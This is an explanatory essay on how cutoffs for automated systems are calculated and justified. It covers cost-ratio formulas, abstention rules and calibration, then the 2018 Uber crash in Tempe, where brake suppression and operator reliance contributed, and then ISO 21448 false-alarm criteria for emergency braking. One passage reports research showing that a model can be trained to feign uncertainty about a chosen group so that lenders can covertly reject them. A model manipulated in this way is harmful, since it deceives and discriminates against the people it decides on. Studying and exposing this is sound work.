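# Who sets competence thresholds for autonomous systems and how those thresholds are justified

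## What a competence threshold is and how to calculate one

A competence threshold is the level of confidence, risk or performance that an automated system must meet to act alone. Software that brakes a car, reads a scan, matches a face or answers a question needs a threshold because it sometimes errs and its evidence is nearly always a matter of degree. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) described the purpose of a threshold as converting graded evidence into a yes or a no.

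A competence threshold can be either an operating cutoff or an approval standard. An operating cutoff is a number or rule inside a running system that determines, case by case, whether the system acts, warns, abstains or hands over control. An approval standard is the level of performance a system must show before anyone may use it. Before selling a self-parking car, for example, the manufacturer might require 9,990 clean manoeuvres out of 10,000 in testing, which is an approval standard. On the street, the car's software estimates whether a gap is long enough and offers to park only if the estimate clears a set figure, which is an operating cutoff. A mediocre parking system can pass a strict test by declining every tight gap, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff used during the test.

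The same car can hold back in three ways. In abstention, the system measures a gap, cannot determine whether the car will fit, and leaves the parking to the driver. In an alert, the sensors detect something that may be a post while the driver is reversing by hand, and the system beeps, but the driver still decides what to do. In disengagement, automated control ends halfway into the space, either because the driver grabs the wheel or because the software ends the attempt. Abstention leaves the driver without the service, and an alert takes some of the driver's attention. Disengagement leaves a person with a task already in motion, and that person needs time to take over.

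### Weighing false alarms against misses

An alert system can warn of a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to warn of one that does (a miss). Moving the cutoff for an alert makes one error less common and the other more common. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast-cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% does not change the test's accuracy, but doctors might then find 95 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women.

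Which cutoff is better depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct responses cost nothing. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Alerting is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

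which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 99), or a 1% probability. At that probability, 100 alerts produce, on average, 99 false alarms and prevent one miss, so the harm they cause equals the harm they prevent.

Signal-detection theorists worked out a version of this rule in 1954. Pauker and Kassirer brought it into medicine in 1975, according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the general principle for machine learning, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. It is easy to get the cutoff slightly wrong, because a ratio of costs gives odds and the cutoff is a probability. For example, sample code from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, assigns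 a cost of 1 to a false alarm and 5 to a miss and gives the theoretical cutoff as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.

Correct responses often cause harm too, as when treatment injures a sick patient. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scores each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for an undetected cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for an unneeded operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the score by 95 − 15 = 80, while an unneeded operation raises it by 5, so the cutoff is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

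At a cutoff of 6%, the model has a sensitivity of 98% (the share of real cases it flags) and a specificity of 61% (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). Wynants and colleagues also report that a cutoff of 31% produces the fewest total mistakes, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. Anyone who chooses the 31% cutoff for its accuracy misses 12 cancers in 100 instead of 2, and assumes, probably without noticing, that a missed cancer is no worse than a needless operation.

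### Why most alerts can be false

The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 cases, of which 1% are real. It flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. If 10% of the cases were real, the same detector would produce 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 67%.

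A cutoff that gives a value of 15% can still be a good choice. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 495 false alarms do 495 units of harm and the 90 detections prevent 8,910. But this calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, and that stops being true once people who receive many needless alerts begin to dismiss them all, which researchers call alert fatigue.

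The right cutoff also depends on the action that follows an alert. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived to discharge. Such an error does little harm if it only prompts doctors to look more closely at a patient, but it could kill the patient if it leads them to limit treatment, a use the paper warns against.

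A sound probability already reflects the base rate, meaning how common real cases are, but many instruments instead produce a raw reading, such as eye pressure or a similarity score. For these, Swets and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the ratio of non-cases to real cases by the ratio of what is at stake in each. The result is how many times more common a reading must be among real cases than among non-cases before it justifies an alert. If 1% of cases are real and a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the result is 99 × 1/99 = 1. If 10% are real, it is 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, a far more lenient threshold. An organisation that copies a raw-score cutoff to a population with a different base rate therefore changes its policy without meaning to. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply this point to a debate in the philosophy of science about whether moral values should affect how much evidence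 a conclusion needs. They argue that values alone cannot set the threshold, because it also depends on base rates.

### Abstention and the price of lost service

A system that can decline a case needs a second rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern-recognition systems. Let q be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Acting on that answer has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_error. Abstaining costs C_abstain whatever the truth turns out to be: a delay, a person's time, a customer turned away. Acting is cheaper when

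q > 1 − C_abstain / C_error.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated the rule and noted that a higher cutoff means more rejected cases and fewer errors. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a system should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

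Suppose an error costs 20 and an abstention costs 1. The system should act only when it is more than 95% likely to be right, since 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Now suppose the owner reconsiders what it loses when the system stops, in fares, complaints or staff hours, and raises the cost of an abstention to 4. The cutoff falls to 1 − 4/20 = 0.80, so the system can act in cases it would previously have passed to someone else. Its sensors, software and rate of mistakes on any given kind of case are the same. The only change is that the owner puts a higher value on availability, which is the share of time or cases in which the system delivers its service without stopping, warning or handing over.

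For example, suppose that 700 of 1,000 cases lie above the 0.95 cutoff, and the system gets 99% of those right. Another 200 lie between 0.80 and 0.95, and it gets 88% of them right. The remaining 100 lie below 0.80, and it gets 65% of them right.

| Cutoff | Cases handled | Errors | Error rate in handled cases | Total cost if an abstention costs 1 | Total cost if an abstention costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
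| 0.95 | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 440 | 1,340 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 31 | 3.4% | 720 | 1,020 |
| None | 1,000 | 66 | 6.6% | 1,320 | 1,320 |

The share of cases that a system handles itself is its coverage. In this example, coverage rises from 70% to 90% to 100%, and the error rate rises with it. Engineers plot error rate against coverage and choose a point on the curve. The strict cutoff is cheapest at a price of 1, but the looser one is cheapest at a price of 4. Moving from the strict cutoff to the looser one adds 24 errors, all affecting people among the 200 borderline cases.

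### When the probabilities are wrong

Both rules take a probability as input, and that probability must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. Among 100 women to whom a model gives a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 should have it. If an overconfident system reports 0.95 for cases that it gets right only 80% of the time, an owner who chose the strict cutoff in the table is in practice using the loose one.

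Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they proposed a separate cutoff for each class of answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a cutoff of 0.8 only has to establish which side of 0.8 a case falls on. Whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the difficulty when it says that the rule requires exact probabilities and that nobody has them. Calibration matters most close to the cutoff, so testers can concentrate their checks there.

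A well-calibrated system can still be unable to tell its easy cases from its hard ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on abstention, shows why standard recalibration does not fix this: it rescales the confidence scores but keeps the cases in the same order, so any ranking errors remain.

A stricter cutoff can lower accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that this can happen when cases in some band of confidence are more accurate than the cases above it. One of its tests used film ratings split by date, with a count of past observations as the confidence score. Raising the cutoff produced three drops in accuracy, as many as abstaining at random. Scores based on recent behaviour or on disagreement between models reduced this to one or two. A count of past observations can be high even when the data are out of date, so a cutoff that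 worked at launch needs to be rechecked as conditions change.

### Who sets the number, and on what grounds

Several parties can set a threshold. The developer chooses a default, and usually has both the best data on the system's errors and a commercial interest in its use. The operator, meaning the hospital, police force or taxi company that runs the system, can often adjust that default. A regulator can make some level of performance a legal condition of use, and a standards body can write methods and limits that regulators later adopt. Front-line users, such as drivers and nurses, also in effect set a threshold when they ignore alerts or switch them off.

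They can defend their choice in four main ways. The first is to weigh costs, as in the two rules above.

A threshold can also be set by comparing the system with a human. Chow's rule covers this if, when the system abstains, the case goes to a person who is right with probability h and whose time costs s. Abstaining then costs (1 − h) × C_error + s, and the system should act when q > h − s / C_error. With a person who is right 97% of the time, a time cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the cutoff is 0.92. The system may act even when it is somewhat less accurate than the person, because acting saves the person's time. The calculation assumes that someone has measured the person's accuracy and that the person is free to take the case.

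A setter can also choose a target error rate and derive the cutoff from it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) does this for software that identifies molecules. The user states a tolerable error rate, and a statistical procedure finds the cutoff that lets the software handle the most cases while keeping the risk of exceeding that rate small, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. Such a target usually applies to the average error rate. In the table, the 0.80 cutoff comfortably meets a 5% target even though the system errs in 12% of the borderline cases.

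The remaining justification is the workload that people can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) deals with situations where nobody can quantify the loss from an abstention, but staff can process only a limited number of abstained cases. If they can process 100 of the 1,000 cases in the table, the cutoff has to be 0.80, regardless of the loss from an error.

These reasons can all lead to the same number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of posing the problem: assign a loss to abstention, cap the error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. It proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule: act when the expected loss on a case is below some level. An owner who weights lost service at 4, one who accepts an error rate of about 3.4% and one whose staff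 can take 100 cases would all arrive at 0.80. An outsider who finds 0.80 in the software cannot tell which of them chose it without a written record of the reasoning.

Such records are often missing. Dominitz and Manski searched the literature after 1975 and concluded that practitioners have generally not derived their thresholds from costs. Many use 0.5 by convention, which makes sense if the two errors are equally bad and the model is correct. American guidance on preventing breast cancer recommends some form of preventive treatment when a woman's five-year risk reaches 1.7%, whatever her age or other illnesses. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of that figure in the documentation. Under the cost rule, a 1.7% threshold implies that the benefit of treating a woman who would have developed cancer is about 58 times the harm of treating one who would not, which the panel may have believed.

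A poor cutoff can remove most of the benefit of a good model. Dominitz and Manski measured the largest welfare loss a decision-maker could suffer, compared with the best possible choices, in an example where both kinds of error matter equally. With a correct model, the largest loss was zero at a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.40 at a cutoff of 0.9, compared with 0.50 for someone with no data.

Some cutoffs are chosen for convenience. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) examined creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble. Two standard intensive-care scores use a creatinine threshold of 3.5 mg/dL. In hospital records, the risk of death peaked near that value and then fell among patients with higher readings. The researchers think this is because patients above the threshold receive treatment that would also help some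 of those below it. The evidence is observational, though the use of kidney-replacement therapy does rise where the risk falls.

### Whose costs count

The formulas return a cutoff for any costs someone enters, but they don't determine whose costs to count. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) gives the example of a business that accepts a weaker fraud detector when fraud costs it less. That is sensible for the business, but its calculation may leave out the harm to a customer whose payment the detector wrongly blocks. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors tend to value medical outcomes differently from patients, and that a calculation for society would include lost working time, which a hospital's accounts leave out. They also note that in 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk level at which guidelines recommend preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and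 that a national task force later raised it.

Approval standards raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries and found no good general guidance on how to define an acceptable level of risk. Whoever defines it has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the expense of making a system safer should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but the first two decisions are value judgements, often made by people who don't bear the consequences of errors.

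People harmed by a system's abstention don't always know why it happened. Rabanser shows that an operator can train a model to report false uncertainty about a chosen group of people while it stays accurate for everyone else. A lender could use this to turn away applicants from that group, who would see only a system that was too unsure to decide.

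## The one-second braking delay in Uber's Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car never braked hard, partly because of cutoffs Uber chose, including a rule that delayed emergency braking by one second.

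The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, described the software in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also covers the company and Rafaela Vasquez, the operator Uber paid to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the software failed.

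### How the braking rules worked

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or jerk, the rate at which braking changes, above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s². Uber chose both limits. Police tests at the scene showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s².

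When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it withheld the braking it had planned while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert that the delay had begun.

If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits would avoid a collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded a warning and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car would therefore brake at the full 7 m/s² if a pedestrian was just far enough away for it to avoid hitting her, but would only slow gradually if she was a few metres closer.

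Uber's emergency cutoff therefore measured how violent the car's response would have to be, not how probable the danger was.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
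| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible and suppression begins |
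| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends and the warning sounds |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Uber had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. So while Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel alongside the car. The emergency rules applied only when she was already in front of the car.

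Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have made little difference. When the delay began, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within Uber's braking limits, so the rule that applied after the delay would have produced the same warning and gradual slowdown a second earlier. Braking to reduce the impact speed would have helped more, but the jerk limit, which restricted how quickly braking could increase, would have weakened it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming instant brake response, gives an impact speed in the low to mid 30s mph if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact with a limit of 5 m/s³. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

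The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brakes might have prevented the crash, but Uber disabled them whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. In 17, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. Braking that seems able only to soften a collision may therefore prevent one, which is a further reason to doubt Uber's rule against such braking.

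Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real XC90 on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Uber's reason for the delay

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The worry was realistic, because a car that brakes hard for no reason on a 45 mph road risks being rear-ended. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the records don't show how many of those followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective"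 in a system still under development.

Avoiding false alarms is a better reason for the one-second delay than for the rule that came after it. A hazard that persists through a one-second check is less likely to be a false alarm, yet the car still would not brake hard if a collision seemed unavoidable. The NTSB concluded that this rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The delay also relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped short of her. The last chance to stop therefore came about 2 seconds before impact, 0.8 seconds before suppression began. An operator who reacted when the software detected the emergency would have been too late to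 stop, so the arrangement could work reliably only if the operator spotted dangers before the software did.

Engineers at Uber seem to have made the same assumption. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit. It quoted an email from a year earlier in which several engineers said they were turning off emergency actions such as slamming on the brakes. They reasoned that these actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. But leaving emergencies to the operator is also risky if the operator might not take over in time.

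The same investigation described a commercial motive. Two days before the engineers' email, a product team circulated a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Employees told Business Insider that managers wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth ride planned for around April 2018. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, relayed similar reporting from The New York Times. These accounts are good evidence that managers wanted smooth rides, but weaker evidence that the engineers restricted the brakes for that reason. In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason. The connection to comfort rests mainly on the timing and employees' inferences, and the NTSB did not include comfort among Uber's reasons for action suppression.

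### What Uber knew about its operators

After reviewing decades of research, the NTSB concluded that people who supervise automated systems are very poor at catching failures. They also get worse as failures become rarer, an effect called automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip.

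Uber banned phone use and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing the other nine. It therefore had evidence before the crash that some operators were not watching the road, but its braking rules still depended on operators.

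Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more test cars. Some employees had raised safety concerns, according to Fortune (2018), which cited The New York Times. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a pedestrian or object to the operator using a phone. If Business Insider dated the engineers' email correctly, Uber made its cars more dependent on the operator in the same autumn that it removed the second person.

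### Whether the car should have been on the road

Uber's explanation, as the NTSB recorded it, gave neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison between the harm of a needless stop and the harm of hitting someone. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, a car that minimizes expected harm should brake whenever the probability of hitting one exceeds about 0.1%. Immature software might estimate a probability that high so often that the braking would make the car unusable or endanger the traffic behind it.

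Uber dealt with this problem by suppressing the brakes. It could instead have concluded that the software was not yet good enough to drive at 45 mph, at night, on a road that people were known to cross on foot. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. More work in simulation, on closed courses or on slower streets would have taken time and left Uber with fewer test miles. Suppressing the brakes saved that time and passed much of the risk to pedestrians, who had no say.

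*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* reasonably defends testing imperfect cars in public on the grounds that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes and human supervision exists to catch them. It places the primary fault with the safety driver and Uber's procedures for safety drivers. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash. But the defence requires supervision that works, and Uber had made little effort to check that it did. The article also concedes that the worse the software is, the more opportunities there are for an operator's lapse to kill someone.

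No regulator required Uber to make this case. Arizona did not require companies that tested with a person in the car to submit an application or safety plan. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, had published only voluntary guidance. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because none required cars to have it. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. In effect, Uber set both the operating cutoffs and the approval standard.

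Badly chosen oversight can also distort cutoffs. California requires companies to report each year how often their test cars' software disengages. The NTSB cited the researchers Koopman and Osyk, who warned that a developer can improve this figure by making the software slower to give up control, which could mean driving closer to the limits of safety.

### What Uber changed

Uber halted public testing the day after the crash. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the delay and testing the effect. The car now braked in an emergency even when braking could only soften the impact, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

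Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This suggests that Uber could have limited where and how fast the car drove instead of restricting its brakes. It does not prove that the March 2018 car could have driven safely at 45 mph with its brakes unrestricted, because the lower speed and the newer software both made it easier to avoid an increase in false alarms. Uber also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency brakes on by moving its own radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system takes priority.

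The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time to avoid her. Uber also went back to putting two people in each car, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

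### Who was held responsible

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The braking rules appear in the detailed findings but not in the statement of probable cause.

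This ranking is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own description of prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. If researchers expect inattention, the decision to rely on one lightly supervised person seems at least as important as that person's lapse. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable and avoidable. He also applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber, because it had removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

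The criminal case focused on Vasquez. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because Maricopa had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019, Yavapai's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and referred Vasquez to the police for further investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*, 2019). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, warned against reading the prosecutor's letter as an exoneration of Uber (quoted in Stanford CIS, *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman*).

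Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported criticism from street safety advocates that the case held her accountable but not her employer or the car's designers. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Her lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own. They also argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

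Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this removed the chance of a court precedent on liability for self-driving cars. With no civil trial and no charges against the company, no court ruled on whether Uber's braking rules were reasonable.

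## False alarms in automatic emergency braking and the SOTIF standard

Uber restricted its test cars' brakes because it feared false alarms, which can cause needless stops and rear-end crashes. Carmakers face the same risk with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes an ordinary car when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted.

The danger of needless braking depends largely on how long it lasts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary version of the international standard ISO 21448, describes an AEB system that brakes at up to 0.9 g, about 8.8 m/s², and takes roughly 0.6 seconds to reach that level. Braking for 0.34 seconds slows the car by only about 3 km/h, but braking for one second slows it by about 22 km/h, possibly before the driver behind has touched the brake.

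False alarms in automatic emergency braking often occur without any fault in the car. A manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can may return a radar echo that looks like an obstacle, and the software then brakes as designed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such cases in ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but whose design or performance is not good enough. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from these shortcomings the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults.

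### How ISO 21448 works

The 2019 version applied mainly to emergency braking and driver assistance. The first full edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers every level of automation up to fully driverless cars. ISO has since marked it for revision.

The SOTIF standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. A manhole cover that triggers the brakes is a known hazardous scenario once engineers have seen it happen. A roadside structure that would also trigger them is an unknown hazardous scenario if no test car has passed it yet. Engineers try to fix the known hazards and use extensive road tests and simulations to find the unknown ones.

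Engineers first evaluate the risk by asking how severe the harm from a needless stop could be and whether the people involved could prevent it. On a busy road, the driver behind may be too close to stop, so the risk needs attention. The company then specifies an acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk it will treat as tolerable (clause 6.5 of the standard), and looks for conditions that could trigger the hazard.

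If the risk is too high, the company can improve the sensors or software, or restrict what the system does. For example, it might limit how hard or how long AEB can brake, which makes a false alarm less harmful but can also make the system less effective in a real emergency. Engineers then verify the system by testing it in known hazardous scenarios, and validate it by looking for evidence that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough.

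A car can go on sale with a known hazard. In one of ISO's examples, engineers eliminate every known cause of needless braking except a drinks can moving across the road, which they accept because they assume it is very rare.

The last step is a release review. The 2019 version recommends acceptance if testing was sufficient, the system met its criteria and nobody observed behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If somebody did, the company can still recommend conditional acceptance by presenting evidence that the risk is not unreasonable.

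The standard leaves most of the important choices to the manufacturer. In the 2019 version, only short statements of objectives are binding, and a company can claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it has met them. One objective requires acceptance criteria, but ISO does not set their level. The company also chooses the length of the tests, the split between road and simulation, and the definition of unintended behaviour. It must reduce the risk from unknown scenarios as far as it can "with an acceptable level of effort", and it judges what effort is acceptable.

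The SOTIF standard's flexibility about thresholds is understandable, since no single number would suit both a parking aid and a driverless taxi. But two carmakers could comply with the standard while tolerating very different rates of needless braking.

### Grounds for an acceptance criterion

A common justification for a threshold is that a new system should be no worse than existing ones. Engineers often call this GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good". Another is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. ISO mentions both in the 2019 version of the SOTIF standard.

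Some engineers instead compare the added risk with the risks of everyday life. Under a method from European railways, a new system may add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. If that rate is 20 deaths per 100,000 people a year and the allowed increase is 5%, the system may add one death per 100,000 people a year. A developer can also aim for a positive balance of risks, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes.

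These grounds can lead to different decisions. Suppose a carmaker's current AEB system prevents 100 injuries a year and causes 5 through needless braking, while a new version would prevent 130 and cause 15. The new version has a positive balance, preventing a net 115 injuries a year instead of 95. It also passes the "no worse" test if the company considers all hazards together, which ISO allows. It fails if the company considers needless braking alone, because that would cause three times as many injuries as before.

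Under ALARP, the carmaker would have to ask whether a cheap change could prevent some of the 15 injuries, however good the overall balance. Under the everyday-risk approach, it would ask how much risk each exposed person bears. Fifteen injuries might be acceptable among millions of drivers but too many among a few thousand motorcyclists.

### Setting an acceptable false-alarm rate

Annex B of the 2019 version gives an example of setting a criterion for AEB. The system estimates the probability that an object exists, the probability of hitting it and the time left before impact. It brakes when both probabilities are above their cutoffs and the time is below its cutoff. The example treats a false alarm as hazardous if the car brakes for more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need to brake.

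Engineers first simulate one car following another at the same speed. In each run, the front car brakes needlessly, and the simulation draws a following distance and a reaction time from realistic distributions. This gives P, the share of false alarms that end in a collision.

They then use traffic statistics to calculate how far cars travel, on average, between rear-end collisions. If N is the number of cars, K the distance each one travels in a year and A the yearly number of rear-end collisions in a given speed range, the average distance is NK / A. The tolerable distance between false alarms, D, is

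D = C × P × NK / A,

where C is a safety factor that the company chooses.

Suppose 10 million cars each travel 12,000 km a year and together have 60,000 rear-end collisions a year in the relevant speed range. That is one collision per 2 million km. If 10% of false alarms cause a collision and C is 1, the system may have at most one false alarm per 200,000 km.

ISO's stated goal is that a car with AEB should expose the user to no more risk of a rear-end collision than a car without it. But if C is 1, false alarms alone could cause one collision per 2 million km, which equals the current rate from all causes. The total would double unless AEB also prevented collisions. Even if AEB prevented half of the existing collisions, C would have to be at least 2 to keep the total from rising.

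The formula also gives a gentle bump and a high-speed crash the same weight. It limits only false alarms, so a company could meet the target by raising the cutoffs until the system rarely brakes. The target therefore needs to be paired with a separate requirement for misses. ISO describes the result as a theoretical objective and notes that a false alarm in a car on the market calls for a separate judgement about whether to act.

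### How many test hours a criterion requires

A company that chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate needs evidence that its system meets it. If false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a test of length τ is e^(−λτ). For 95% confidence, the company needs a test so long that a system with a rate of λ would pass only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λτ) = 0.05 gives

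τ = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

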